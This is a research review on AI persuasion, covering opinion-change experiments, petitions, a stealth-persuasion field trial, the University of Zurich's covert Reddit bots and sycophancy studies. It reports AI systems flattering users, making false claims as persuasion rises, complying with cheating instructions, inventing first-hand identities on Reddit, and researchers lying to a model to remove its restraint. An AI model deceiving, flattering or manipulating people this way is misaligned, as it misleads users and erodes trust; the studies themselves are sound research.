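An overlapping team ran an earlier and larger study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025). In it, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 models, which argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. The researchers varied the models, their training and their instructions. A conversation typically moved opinions by 7 to 11 points, and the table shows how much each change added.

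| Change | Added effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in the initial training | +1.6 |
| A reward model that picks the most persuasive reply, open models | +2.3 |
| The same method, commercial models | +0.6 |
| Training on successful past conversations | +0.3 (not statistically significant) |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | +2.3 |
| Information about the person | +0.4 |

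Model size mattered less than many people had feared. The researchers found no reliable link between size and persuasiveness among the commercial models, which their developers had trained further in different ways. Two versions of GPT-4o that are thought to be the same size differed by 3.5 points, more than the predicted gain from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

The reward model in this study predicted how much each of at least 12 candidate replies would change the person's opinion, and the system sent the one with the highest prediction. This made a Llama model small enough to run on a laptop at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Dalmiere and colleagues' comparison stage had added almost nothing, but it reused earlier training data, whereas the reward model here learned from 56,283 additional conversations. A developer who can measure changes of opinion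 on that scale can probably train a model to produce them.

AI was more persuasive when instructed to use facts and evidence than when given any of seven alternative instructions, including telling stories and appealing to the person's own moral values. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion, and information also mattered in the contest with experts. This is some evidence against the view that people ignore facts that contradict their politics.

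However, the models' claims became less accurate as the models became more persuasive. Fact-checking software, which the researchers validated against professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of all claims as accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the figure was 62% when the researchers told it to use information and 78% under other instructions. Using a reward model to pick the most persuasive replies also lowered accuracy by about two points. The researchers estimated that a system combining the most effective methods would move opinions by 15.9 points, and that 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with an average of 16% across the experiments.

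The false claims seem to have been a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. In the later contest with experts, some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were much less accurate. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* that instructing a model to be accurate sharply reduced its power to promote conspiracy theories.

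### Does knowing the person help?

Many warnings about AI persuasion assume that a system will study each person and find the argument that works on them. A well-known experiment by Salvi and colleagues (2025), *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, supports this. The study had 900 people debate either a human or GPT-4. Some debaters received basic facts about their opponent, such as age, education and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these facts, its opponents had 81% higher odds of moving towards its side than a human debater's opponents did. Without them, its advantage was smaller and not statistically significant.

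In the levers study, personal information added only 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5 points. Hackenburg and colleagues tried giving the model the person's opinion and their reasons for it, and training either the model or its reward model on personal data. No method added more than one point in any experiment.

The two studies partly measured different things. Salvi and colleagues' main figure compares a personalised AI with humans, so it includes any advantage GPT-4 had without personal information. The levers study isolates the effect of that information by comparing the same AI with and without personalisation. Salvi and colleagues also spread 900 people over several conditions, so their 81% estimate has a wide confidence interval (26% to 161%) and could easily be too high. The debate format may also have contributed to the difference in results, because GPT-4 had only a short, structured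 exchange in which to use the personal information. In a free conversation, any model can respond to what the person has just said, so a profile adds less.

The levers study is better evidence on whether a profile makes policy arguments more effective. But its models had no previous contact with the participants and knew only a few facts about them. A personal assistant may have months of someone's conversations, and neither experiment tested the effect of that.

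### From opinions to actions

People can report a new opinion in a survey without acting on it, so the same research group also measured what people did. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults. AI models tried to persuade them to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Participants counted as signing only if they went to a separate website and entered their name and email address.

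The conversation made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a petition in the first experiment and 19.7 points in the second. In the first, they also gave about 8p more of a bonus payment to the organisation behind the petition. Hackenburg and colleagues compared these results with earlier trials and found that the effect on signing was similar to, and often larger than, that of in-person canvassing or direct messages.

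Information did not explain these results. In the second experiment, instructing the model to give facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst of eight for producing signatures, with a gain of 16.2 points. Helping people plan exactly how they would act gained 21.2 points, and working up from small requests to larger ones gained 20.6. A model that could combine all the strategies did best, at 23.7. Across conditions, the effect on opinions did not correlate significantly with the effect on signing. This evidence is limited because one experiment had only 15 conditions and the other eight, but it fits Yazan and colleagues' finding that an assistant's manner changed people's confidence in experts but not their decisions.

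Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while signatures increased mostly among those who already supported it. This suggests that to get people to act, the AI often only had to prompt those who already agreed.

### Persuasion outside the laboratory

In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) looked after the US midterm elections of November 2026 for the political effects we would expect if AI were very persuasive, and found almost none. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90% of that spending and lost heavily, and polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points. He also cites OpenAI's first report on foreign influence operations that used its models, none of which gained much of an audience.

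This evidence counts against a very large effect but is a poor test of the laboratory findings. Most of the money paid for advertisements rather than conversations, and the levers study found conversation 41–52% more persuasive than a written message. Polls can also be wrong for many reasons, and a four-point error in one direction could hide a modest effect in the other. OpenAI's first report dates from 2024, before the models used in the contest with experts existed.

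Text-message canvassing is a closer match. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, a growing number of campaigns used AI models to text voters in 2026, and one system can hold thousands of conversations in a day. The typical canvasser in Hackenburg and colleagues' contest had held about 10,000 in their career. But voters have to reply, and Tadepalli reports that in one campaign only 1.7% of those targeted did. Of those who replied, 10–20% stayed for an hour or more. At those rates, a million texts would produce 17,000 replies and between 1,700 and 3,400 long conversations.

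Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that getting people's attention is harder for AI than persuading them. He cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion would cost a campaign $48–75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 by traditional methods. The estimate includes the cost of reaching people, so the saving is only a quarter to a half even though generating text costs almost nothing. It also assumes that a campaign can find enough people willing to talk.

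The best test so far is a field experiment on ordinary chatbot use. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) recruited 3,160 registered voters to use an assistant they had built to be similar to ChatGPT. After four weeks, they divided the users at random. For eight weeks, one group's assistant quietly argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular state payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. The others used an unmodified assistant, and some of them ended with a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

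The eight weeks of quiet argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. If the proposal had been on a ballot, the open conversation would have shifted the vote by 21 percentage points. The quiet argument would have shifted it by about one point, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

Tadepalli and Simon's explanation, that the assistant had few opportunities to persuade, is partly right. It raised basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the users in its group never encountered the subject, even though the researchers had added a news story and suggested topics to create openings. But scarce opportunities do not explain everything, because the estimated effect on people who did receive the arguments was still only 0.068 standard deviations. Users whose habits offered the most openings also had more than twice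 as many conversations about basic income as those whose habits offered the fewest, but their opinions moved no further.

Velez and colleagues suggest that the conversations contained too little argument. Sentences mentioning basic income totalled about 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 when the persuasion was open. When the researchers gave the assistant similar instructions about social media and paid people to discuss that subject with it, opinions moved by 0.168 standard deviations. Users who received the quiet persuasion rated the assistant as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

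Hackenburg and colleagues, the experimenters on the other side, accept much of this. They acknowledge in all three of their papers that people may not sit through such conversations unless they are paid. The two bodies of evidence are therefore consistent. An AI model can change many minds if people will discuss a subject with it at length, but campaigns have so far found few people who will. Claims that AI has already transformed elections go beyond this evidence. So does the conclusion that AI is persuasive only in the laboratory, because the open conversation worked on the same population that the quiet campaign barely moved.

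The experiments could also understate what AI can do, because a debate with a stranger over a policy barely tests its ability to build relationships, capture attention or shape preferences. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, agrees that present systems probably don't beat professionals outside the lab. But he counts all three as persuasion, and says that people understand AI's abilities in them much less well than its abilities in mathematics or cybersecurity.

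### Assistants that nobody told to persuade

In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers told the model which side to argue, so the results show what such models can do when told to persuade. They are poor evidence of what an approval-optimised assistant does when a user asks for help.

The two versions of GPT-4o come closest to showing how ordinary product training affects persuasiveness. As far as outsiders know, OpenAI had not trained the later version to persuade. When the researchers told both versions to argue, the later one was 3.5 points more persuasive, and the share of its claims that were accurate was about 12.5 points lower. OpenAI changed many things between the two, so nobody outside the company can say whether rewards for user approval caused these differences. But a developer can evidently make a model more persuasive without trying to.

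Rewarding approval may also make a model less inclined to argue. Velez and colleagues had the assistant answer each of 437 messages from their users twice, once under the quiet instructions and once under the openly persuasive ones. A public reward model scored the quiet replies 0.41 standard deviations higher. An assistant trained on scores like these would learn to avoid arguing openly against the user. That would protect users from being lectured about basic income, but also discourage the assistant from making a sustained case against a bad lease.

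An AI persuader can get people's attention more easily in personal advice than in politics. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that only about 0.01% of US conversations with Claude in one week of September 2026 asked for a voting recommendation. The man with the café plan raised the subject himself, wanted a long answer and came back a week later. He also resembles the people in the petition experiments who already supported the cause. An assistant affected what they did without having to change their minds, and it would not have to change his either. It takes experiments on sycophancy to test whether encouragement works as well when no one has told the assistant to give it.

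## Is AI persuasion free of restraints that bind humans?

A salesman who misleads a customer may feel guilty, lose his neighbours' business or end up in court, and he has limited time to persuade people. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) argues that AI systems escape many of these limits. An AI system can draft many replies and send the one most likely to persuade. It has no personal reputation to lose. It never tires, so it can keep talking to people whom others find exhausting, and it can encourage a patient to exercise every day when his doctor sees him only every few months. It can also play any role, and people may trust a model that plays a therapist more than they should.

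Taken together, these points describe a persuader that feels no shame, pays no price when people catch it lying and can practise without limit. But calling AI persuasion "unconstrained" runs together three claims:

- AI systems have fewer inner restraints, such as conscience.
- They face fewer outer restraints, such as gossip and lawsuits.
- They are under stronger pressure towards whatever works.

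A persuader's scruples may not match the outside pressures on them. A con artist has few scruples but fears the police, while a conscientious fundraiser may still be under heavy pressure to meet a target. The table lists six restraints.

| Restraint | How well it binds humans | Does an AI system lack it? | What stands in its place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscience and sympathy | Most people, some of the time; con artists hardly at all | It has none that anyone can count on | Training and instructions |
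| Reputation among people who compare notes | Strongly in a small town; weakly for anyone who can move on | Yes, but its maker has one | The company's name |
| Time and effort | Almost everyone | Almost entirely | The listener's patience |
| Openness to being persuaded in return | Friends and colleagues; seldom salespeople or demagogues | It may give way, but nothing lasting changes | Users' ratings |
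| Legal liability | People with money or a licence to lose | Yes | The liability of the companies that make and use it |
| Limited trial and error | Everyone, though advertisers less than most | Largely | The developer's choice of what to reward |

### Conscience

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when somebody asks an agent to cheat. Participants wrote instructions for an agent that would report ten die rolls for them, and they earned a cent for every point reported. The agent was either another person, who had a financial incentive to follow the instructions, or one of four language models. In a second experiment, the agent declared the participant's income, and a 35% tax on the declared amount went to the Red Cross.

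When told to cheat as much as possible, human agents complied about 25–40% of the time. The models complied about 60% of the time in the tax experiment and 95% in the die experiment. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the exact rates are out of date, but they show that the ordinary training of commercial models had done little to reproduce people's reluctance to cheat for someone else.

Human conscience was not a reliable restraint either, since a sizeable minority of people cheated for a stranger when told to. People's honesty also depends on whom they are dealing with. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* cites an experiment by Cohn and colleagues in which people cheated about three times as much when dealing with a machine as with a person. In another experiment it cites, people who had to choose someone to divide money on their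 behalf tended to pick whoever would give the least away.

Köbis and colleagues also found that people were more willing to cheat when they could have a machine do it without telling it how. About 95% of participants were honest when they reported die rolls themselves. That fell to about 75% when they wrote explicit rules for a program, 50% when they chose the examples it would learn from, and 15% when they turned a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". Cheating on a die roll for a few cents is very different from making a product decision. Still, a company that rewards approval is in much the same position as the people with the dial, because it sets a goal and nobody there has to tell the assistant to flatter users.

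### Reputation and the law

A shopkeeper in a small town who cheats one customer can expect the others to hear about it. This risk to reputation is a weak restraint on anyone who can leave town or open a new online account, and a demagogue's supporters may admire him more after a scandal. An AI assistant's conversations are mostly private and differ between users, which makes it harder for users to compare what they were told.

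The company behind the assistant does have a reputation, which is in one respect more fragile than a salesman's, since a fault in the model is visible to millions of people at once. The GPT-4o update lasted only days, but its flattery was easy to notice. Burtell and Woodside argue that companies have an economic reason to avoid obvious falsehoods but no similar reason to avoid subtle ones, and may even gain from plausible falsehoods that users are unlikely to catch. Jones and colleagues' experiments support this argument, because students who got no feedback relied on the always-wrong adviser about as much as on the always-right one.

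A model cannot pay damages or go to prison, so any legal claim has to be against the company that made it or the business that used it. In 2023, Burtell and Woodside thought usable legal remedies could make companies much more careful, but they knew of no major case that had succeeded.

They also point out a gap in consumer law. The US Federal Trade Commission does not act against "puffery", such as an advertiser's claim that its product is the best ever, presumably because customers recognise it for what it is. People might take the same words more seriously from an assistant they trust. Telling a man that his café plan is bold and well thought through is puffery in this sense, since it states no fact a court could find false, but he asked for the assistant's opinion and may not be on his guard.

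### Openness to being persuaded in return

A friend who argues with the man about his café might end up agreeing with him. That risk gives her a reason to listen and makes the exchange fairer, though few salespeople or demagogues take such a risk.

An assistant often gives way when a user disagrees, sometimes far too readily, as the "Are you sure?" tests of sycophancy showed. But the conversation does not change the model itself, so the next user meets the position that the last one argued against. If the company trains the model on user ratings, users do change it over time, but they do so through what they liked. A user who wins an argument with the assistant has no special influence over what it tells anyone else.

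### The work of finding an argument

The effort required to persuade people limits both honest and dishonest persuaders. Law, advertising and politics employ many educated people to work out what to say. *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (Wojtowicz, 2024) cites a well-known estimate that persuasion accounts for a quarter of GDP, and offers a mathematical reason why the work takes so many people.

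In his model, a persuader has a set of facts and chooses which to mention. The listener updates on the mentioned facts exactly as probability theory requires. The persuader must determine whether any selection of facts will raise the listener's belief in a claim to a given level.

Checking a proposed selection of facts is quick, because the persuader only has to work out how probable the claim is given those facts. Finding a persuasive selection is harder, because one fact can change how much another matters. The closure of two cafés counts against opening a third, but much less if the listener also hears that both owners retired. The persuader therefore cannot score each fact separately and keep the best ones, and 30 facts allow more than a billion selections.

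Wojtowicz's theorem states that this problem is NP-complete. Problems of this kind have solutions that are quick to check, but nobody knows a method that finds them quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe that there isn't one. (The part of the result about the difficulty of finding a solution goes by the name "NP-hard".)

The usual way to prove that a problem is hard is to rewrite a problem already known to be hard as the new one. Wojtowicz uses the exact cover problem, which is to decide whether some of the sets in a collection together contain every element exactly once. His argument has a gap because he treats sets with no element common to all of them as sets that do not overlap. For example, the sets {1,2}, {2,3} and {1,3} have no element common to all three, but every pair overlaps.

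The theorem is still true, and can be proved using a different hard problem, set cover. This is the problem of deciding whether some k sets from a collection of n together contain every element, with overlaps allowed. In the persuasion version, each element is a way the café could fail, and each set is a fact that rules out the failures in it. Each fact also rules out one of n ways the café could succeed, a different one for each fact. One more failure cannot be ruled out by any fact. That failure and each success have a weight of 1, and every other failure has a weight of n.

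If k facts rule out all the other failures, the listener's belief that the café will succeed is:

(n − k)/(n − k + 1)

If even one of the other failures remains, the belief is at most n/(2n + 1), which is below one half. So for any k smaller than n, the persuader can reach the level in the formula only by finding k or fewer facts that rule out all the other failures, which is the set cover problem. With ten facts, for example, a belief of 7/8 requires three or fewer that rule out all those failures.

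The listener is at a disadvantage because it is harder to find a selection of facts that supports a claim than to check that it does. He can see that the facts he has heard support the claim, but he would have to do the work of finding a selection that supports the opposite.

This difficulty applies to computers as much as to people. But the theorem is about the worst case, and Wojtowicz notes that cherry-picking can be easy, as when someone reports only the highest of a series of measurements. Persuaders also usually need only a good enough selection of facts, and a model can draft and compare dozens while a person is writing one. These advantages do not make a listener's attention easier to get. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) separate two steps in persuasion, receiving a message and accepting it, and a better selection of facts mainly helps with acceptance.

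The listener can also search for arguments quickly. The man could ask a second assistant for the strongest case against his café and get it within seconds, which customers of persuasive salesmen could not do before. But if the first answer pleases him, he has little reason to look for another.

### Effort as evidence

Effort also protects listeners by showing who means what they say. Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2024), in *Undermining Mental Proof*, use the term "mental proof" for a visible action that certifies something others cannot see about a person's mind. Some mental proofs work because faking them would not be worth the effort. Others work because they are hard to perform without the right knowledge, as with answering an interviewer's follow-up questions.

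To write a good apology, a person has to work out what happened and why it hurt, which shows understanding, and spend time on it, which shows that the friendship matters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that forgiveness is worth 10 units of effort to anyone who has hurt a friend, and that a thoughtful apology takes 4 units for someone who cares about the friend and 15 for someone who doesn't. Only the person who cares will write it, so the friend can take it as evidence of caring. If AI reduces the effort to 1 unit for both people, both will send the apology, and the friend can no longer tell from it who cares. If AI only halves the effort, to 2 and 7.5 units, both will still send it when forgiveness is worth 10, but only the person who cares will when forgiveness is worth between 2 and 7.5.

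Wojtowicz and DeDeo cite experiments by Glikson and Asscher in which people found an apology less sincere, and were less likely to forgive, when the writer had used AI heavily. Using AI to correct spelling had neither effect.

The same reasoning applies to what an assistant writes on its own behalf. If a friend sends the man two careful pages about his café, they are evidence that she gave up an evening for him. Two careful pages from an assistant are not evidence of any such effort, because it produces them for everyone. But he has a lifelong habit of taking detailed attention as a sign of care, so the assistant can give that impression without claiming to care about him.

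People can stop treating well-tailored writing as a sign of effort once they know it takes little. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com. Before language models were widely used, tailoring an application to the job took effort and predicted who would do the job well. An application that was one standard deviation better tailored helped a worker as much as cutting the asking price by $26. Once language models were widely used, employers valued tailoring much less, and it no longer predicted success. Galdin and Silbert also simulated the earlier market without this signal. In the simulation, the most able fifth of workers got 19% fewer jobs and the least able fifth got 14% more, although the total economic loss was only 1%.

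*Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025), another study of freelance job applications, also found that cover letters had become less informative, but that employers responded by giving more weight to applicants' past work on the platform. It found no evidence of a change in wages or in how many workers and employers found a match. So people can manage without the evidence of effort if they have a record to consult, but someone who wants to know whether an assistant's encouragement is worth anything usually has no such record.

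This adjustment would eventually restrain AI persuaders too, since people aren't persuaded by words they discount. It would also hurt sincere people, whose letters would be discounted as well. Wojtowicz and DeDeo expect it to do the most harm to people without connections, such as a student in a poor country whose thoughtful email to a professor might once have won her a mentor.

### Practice without limit

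The reward model in the levers study was trained on several times as many conversations as a professional canvasser holds in a career. A developer can also train a model on conversations with simulated people, which costs less than paying real people.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, one Qwen and one Llama, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts that an audience would prefer. The audience was 20 invented characters, all played by another model. For each product, candidate or news story, each trained model wrote two messages, and El and Zou trained it on the one that most of the audience preferred. In a second version, the models also learned to predict what the audience would think of each message.

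El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful, but misleading or harmful content still became more common in 18 of 20 comparisons. Misleading sales pitches from the Qwen model rose from 0.9% to 1.4% under the simpler method. False claims in its social media posts rose from 1.7% to 4.8% when the model also predicted the audience's thoughts. Both exceptions involved the Llama model's social media posts, where false claims became rarer.

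Most of the rates stayed low, even where the relative increase was large (the rise from 1.7% to 4.8% is nearly a tripling). The gains in popularity were small too, and the Qwen model's sales pitches became more misleading while winning over almost no additional buyers, so greater dishonesty did not always come with greater success. The training did work on real people in the one case that El and Zou tested, where people preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions to the original model's 56% of the time. The experiment shows that optimising for an audience can make models less honest without anyone intending it, at least in small models with weak safeguards.

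### The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit

The best-known case of lightly restrained AI persuasion outside the laboratory took place on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users. People there post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their mind. In an experiment between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on the forum.

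According to the researchers' summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the system wrote 16 replies to each post. Another model compared them in a knockout tournament, and an account posted the winner, usually after about 15 minutes. The researchers assigned each post at random to one of three versions. In the generic version, the models saw only the post. In the personalised version, they also received another model's guesses about the user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, based on the user's last 100 posts and comments. The third version used a model trained on comments that had earned deltas.

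| Version | Share of comments that earned a delta |
|---|---|
| Generic | 17% |
| Personalised | 18% |
| Trained on past successes | 9% |
| Ordinary human comments | 3% |

These figures need some caution. The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, excluding those that had since disappeared. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* counts 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, about 8%. Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person* criticises the lack of controls for bots and trolls among the accounts' opponents. The human baseline also includes many casual remarks, whereas each AI comment had been chosen over 15 others. Even so, personal information added almost nothing, as in the levers study, and the model trained on what had worked before did worst of the three.

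After the experiment came to light, Reddit let the forum's moderators release the comments. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 of them. In 43% of the comments, the AI claimed an identity for itself, such as a profession or an experience of trauma, and in 46% it referred to the identity of the other user or of some group. Two-thirds did at least one of these. About 65% appealed to first-hand experience and 75% to outside sources such as laws or research. Many contained cues that encourage snap judgements. For instance, 44% offered a vivid case as proof that something is common.

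Burtell and Woodside listed the lack of first-hand experience as one reason AI might be less persuasive than people. For example, a model can't have tasted the food in a restaurant it reviews. But the models on Reddit made up first-hand experiences, so this weakness limits only systems that are honest about being AI.

Jaidka and Ahmed report that human commenters on the forum appealed to authority much less than the AI did and mixed agreement with disagreement more evenly, whereas 93% of the AI comments contained disagreement. Their human figures come from earlier studies, not the same discussions. A language model did the labelling, though two people checked a sample of its labels for snap-judgement cues and mostly agreed with them. The forum's rules also require direct replies to a post to challenge it, which accounts for some of the disagreement.

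The moderators told users about the experiment in April 2025. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's ban on AI comments. They argued that the subject's importance justified it, that disclosure would have made the study impossible, and that people on the forum had asked for arguments against their views. Casey Fiesler of the University of Colorado called it one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University worried that users would no longer trust that they were arguing with people, a trust the forum depends on.

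Nearly every restraint in the table was present in this case, but each failed or came too late. The researchers were supposed to use their own judgement, reading every comment before posting it, but they let the invented rape victim through. The university's ethics committee had advised them to inform participants as far as possible and to obey the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. Pursuit adds that the committee had approved arguments based on people's values, and that the researchers never sought approval to switch to arguments based on personal profiles.

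The researchers faced reputational and legal pressure only after the experiment was over. The university formally warned the lead researcher, but it also described the risks as minimal and defended the value of the findings. In 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, Reddit's chief lawyer calls the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Reddit banned the accounts, and the researchers decided not to publish.

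The models' own training may also have been a restraint. When the researchers instructed the model to guess users' personal details, they falsely told it that the users had given informed consent and said it need not worry about ethics or privacy. They would not have needed to say this if they had expected the model to profile strangers anyway. iAfrica reported a critic's remark on the irony of having to lie to the AI. Nobody has shown that the model would have refused without the lie, but if it would have, one false sentence was enough to remove that restraint.

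### Can AI be more restrained than people?

There is a serious case that AI persuasion can be restrained. A developer can train a model to follow the same rules with every customer at every hour, whereas an employer can't rewrite a salesman's character. The model also has no rent to pay, commission to earn or grudge to act on. In Köbis and colleagues' experiments, the models almost always reported honestly when the instructions asked for honesty. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls at the end of the user's instructions also stopped most of the cheating. In Costello and colleagues' experiments, an instruction to be accurate restrained the model.

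Three of the four models still cheated more than half the time when given general reminders about fairness and integrity, so the ban had to name the specific offence. Nobody can write such a ban for every way of misleading a user, and a ban on false statements would not have covered the praise for the café.

Burtell and Woodside wrote in 2023 that developers can set every one of a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, but that nobody knew how to set them to make the model honest. People, by contrast, have had thousands of years to learn each other's faults and to build laws, customs and markets that cope with them. Burtell and Woodside add that training a model to be honest could backfire, by leading it to form false beliefs that it can then report sincerely, or by making its lies harder to detect. Developers have since become better at shaping what models do, but the GPT-4o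 update shows that a company that controls all of a model's weights can still be surprised by how the model behaves.

Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can remove its restraints, as someone had done with the Llama model that Dalmiere and colleagues used. The argument that training makes AI safer than a salesman therefore applies much less to a model that anyone can download and alter than to a product that its developer supervises.

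Another reply is that developers limit the optimisation itself. The drift penalty in RLHF keeps a model close to its starting point, whereas a salesman faces no such penalty for changing his manner to sell more. El and Zou cite research in which a similar penalty reduced misbehaviour but made the models perform worse, which gives a company a reason to weaken it. The penalty also discourages improvements in honesty as much as it does flattery.

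A stronger reply is that AI models can be tested more thoroughly than people. A company can put one model through thousands of conversations before release, including many designed to elicit lies, and repeat the whole set after every change, whereas a job applicant gives one interview, on his best behaviour. But tests detect only the problems they are built to detect, and they missed both the flattery of the GPT-4o update and the harm that Williams and colleagues' model did to a few vulnerable users.

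People were optimising persuasion long before AI. Businesses pay salespeople by results, campaigns test slogans before using them, and according to Burtell and Woodside the world spent more than $700 billion on advertising in 2021. An AI system is therefore often better compared with an advertising agency than with a candid friend. However, an agency works through employees, some of whom object to what it asks of them. Most people also recognise an advertisement when they see one, whereas they go to an assistant for advice.

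### Which of the three claims survives?

The claim that AI systems lack inner restraints is not true in general. An AI system has whatever scruples its developers have managed to train into it and its operators have left in place, so it may be more honest than a salesman or, as on Reddit, willing to pose as a rape victim. The claim that AI systems lack outer restraints is partly right. Reputation and the law still apply, but they act on a company rather than on the AI system itself, and they are much more likely to catch an outrageous answer than a pleasant misjudgement about a café.

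The claim that holds up is that AI systems face stronger pressure than human persuaders to use what works. A developer can test more messages on more people than any sales force can, and build the most effective ones into every copy of the system. Human organisations do this more slowly, and lose some of the effect because their staff get tired, forget or refuse. This pressure need not lead to deception if the reward is for correct answers, as in Wen and colleagues' comparison. But in a system trained on approval, what works is whatever people approve of, so the pressure favours honest advice only as far as people can recognise it and are willing to reward it.

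## What does approval-seeking AI do to its users?

Quarrels are a hard test of whether people recognise and reward honest advice, because the honest answer is often that they behaved badly. Suppose the man with the café plan has promised his savings to a landlord without telling his wife, and after they argue about it, he asks an assistant whether he was in the wrong. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied how often AI models side with the person asking in cases like his, and how that support affects people's judgement.

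Eleven models, including GPT-5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, answered three sets of prompts. The first was 3,027 requests for personal advice that people had also answered. The second was 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were at fault. The forum had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong, yet the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average. One poster had left rubbish bags hanging on a tree because a park had no bins, and GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable". The third set was 6,560 statements that mentioned harmful or dishonest acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document. When the models took a clear side on these, they endorsed the act 47% of the time.

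The paper's best-known figure is that AI affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". The counts in Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), a preprint with the same title, show that this means 49 percentage points rather than a relative increase of 49%. In reply to the requests for advice, people endorsed 39% of the askers' actions and the models endorsed 87% on average, a difference of 48 points. The models therefore endorsed actions more than twice as often as people did.

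These rates leave out answers that took no clear side, which were most of the answers from people and from every model. Explicit endorsements made up about 25% of all answers from the models and 12% of all answers from people. The models' rate is still about double, although two of the 11 models were roughly at the human level.

### Being told you were right

The three experiments had 2,405 participants in total. In two of them, people imagined themselves in a dispute where the forum had blamed the author, and read a reply that either approved of their behaviour or criticised it. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a version of GPT-4o over eight rounds of chat. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the person's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite. The table shows the difference, on seven-point scales,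 between people's answers after approval and after criticism.

| | Imagined dispute, first experiment | Imagined dispute, second experiment | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.04 (62%) | +1.53 (43%) | +1.04 (25%) |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 (28%) | −1.03 (21%) | −0.49 (10%) |

In people's own conflicts, willingness to make amends averaged about 4.4 after approval and 4.9 after criticism, so even the approval group leaned slightly towards it. In the imagined disputes, participants also wrote a message to the other person, and 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read approval.

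People rated answers from the AI that took their side 9–15% higher in quality, trusted that AI 6–9% more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. Neither making the replies warm and chatty nor telling people that a human had written them changed the effect on people's judgement.

The experiments had no group without AI, and they had no neutral reply because, according to Cheng and colleagues, participants often took supposedly neutral answers as approval. The differences in the table could therefore come from approval making people surer of themselves, from criticism making them less sure, or from both. The researchers asked for real conflicts that were ambiguous and fairly minor, so nobody knows which participants were at fault, and the critical model disapproved of whatever they had done. The live experiment shows that an AI's verdict on a quarrel affects how people see it, whichever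 way the verdict goes. In practice the verdict usually favours the user. When the researchers gave the same conversations to GPT-4o and GPT-5 without special instructions, both endorsed people's actions about as often as the approving version had.

### Thirty decisions with and without a chatbot

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) compared people who consulted a chatbot with people who did not. About 1,500 American adults each made ten of 30 decisions, 24 of which involved real money. They decided, for example, how much money to put into a stock fund, how much of $3 to send to a stranger, or what a taxpayer owed. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then either decided at once or first talked to GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 for about three minutes. The chatbot came in two versions, one meant to resemble ordinary ChatGPT and one with an extra instruction to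 help people feel confident in their leaning.

The choices of people who leaned in opposite directions differed by an average of 1.03 standard deviations without a chat and 0.81 after a chat with the ordinary version of the AI. If people took sycophantic advice at face value, it would push the two groups further apart.

| | Ordinary chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| How much likelier it was to raise an argument that supported the person's leaning | 29 points | 59 points |
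| Share of its arguments that supported the leaning | 62% | 77% |
| Change in the gap between the two groups, compared with no chat | −0.22 standard deviations | −0.03 (not statistically significant) |

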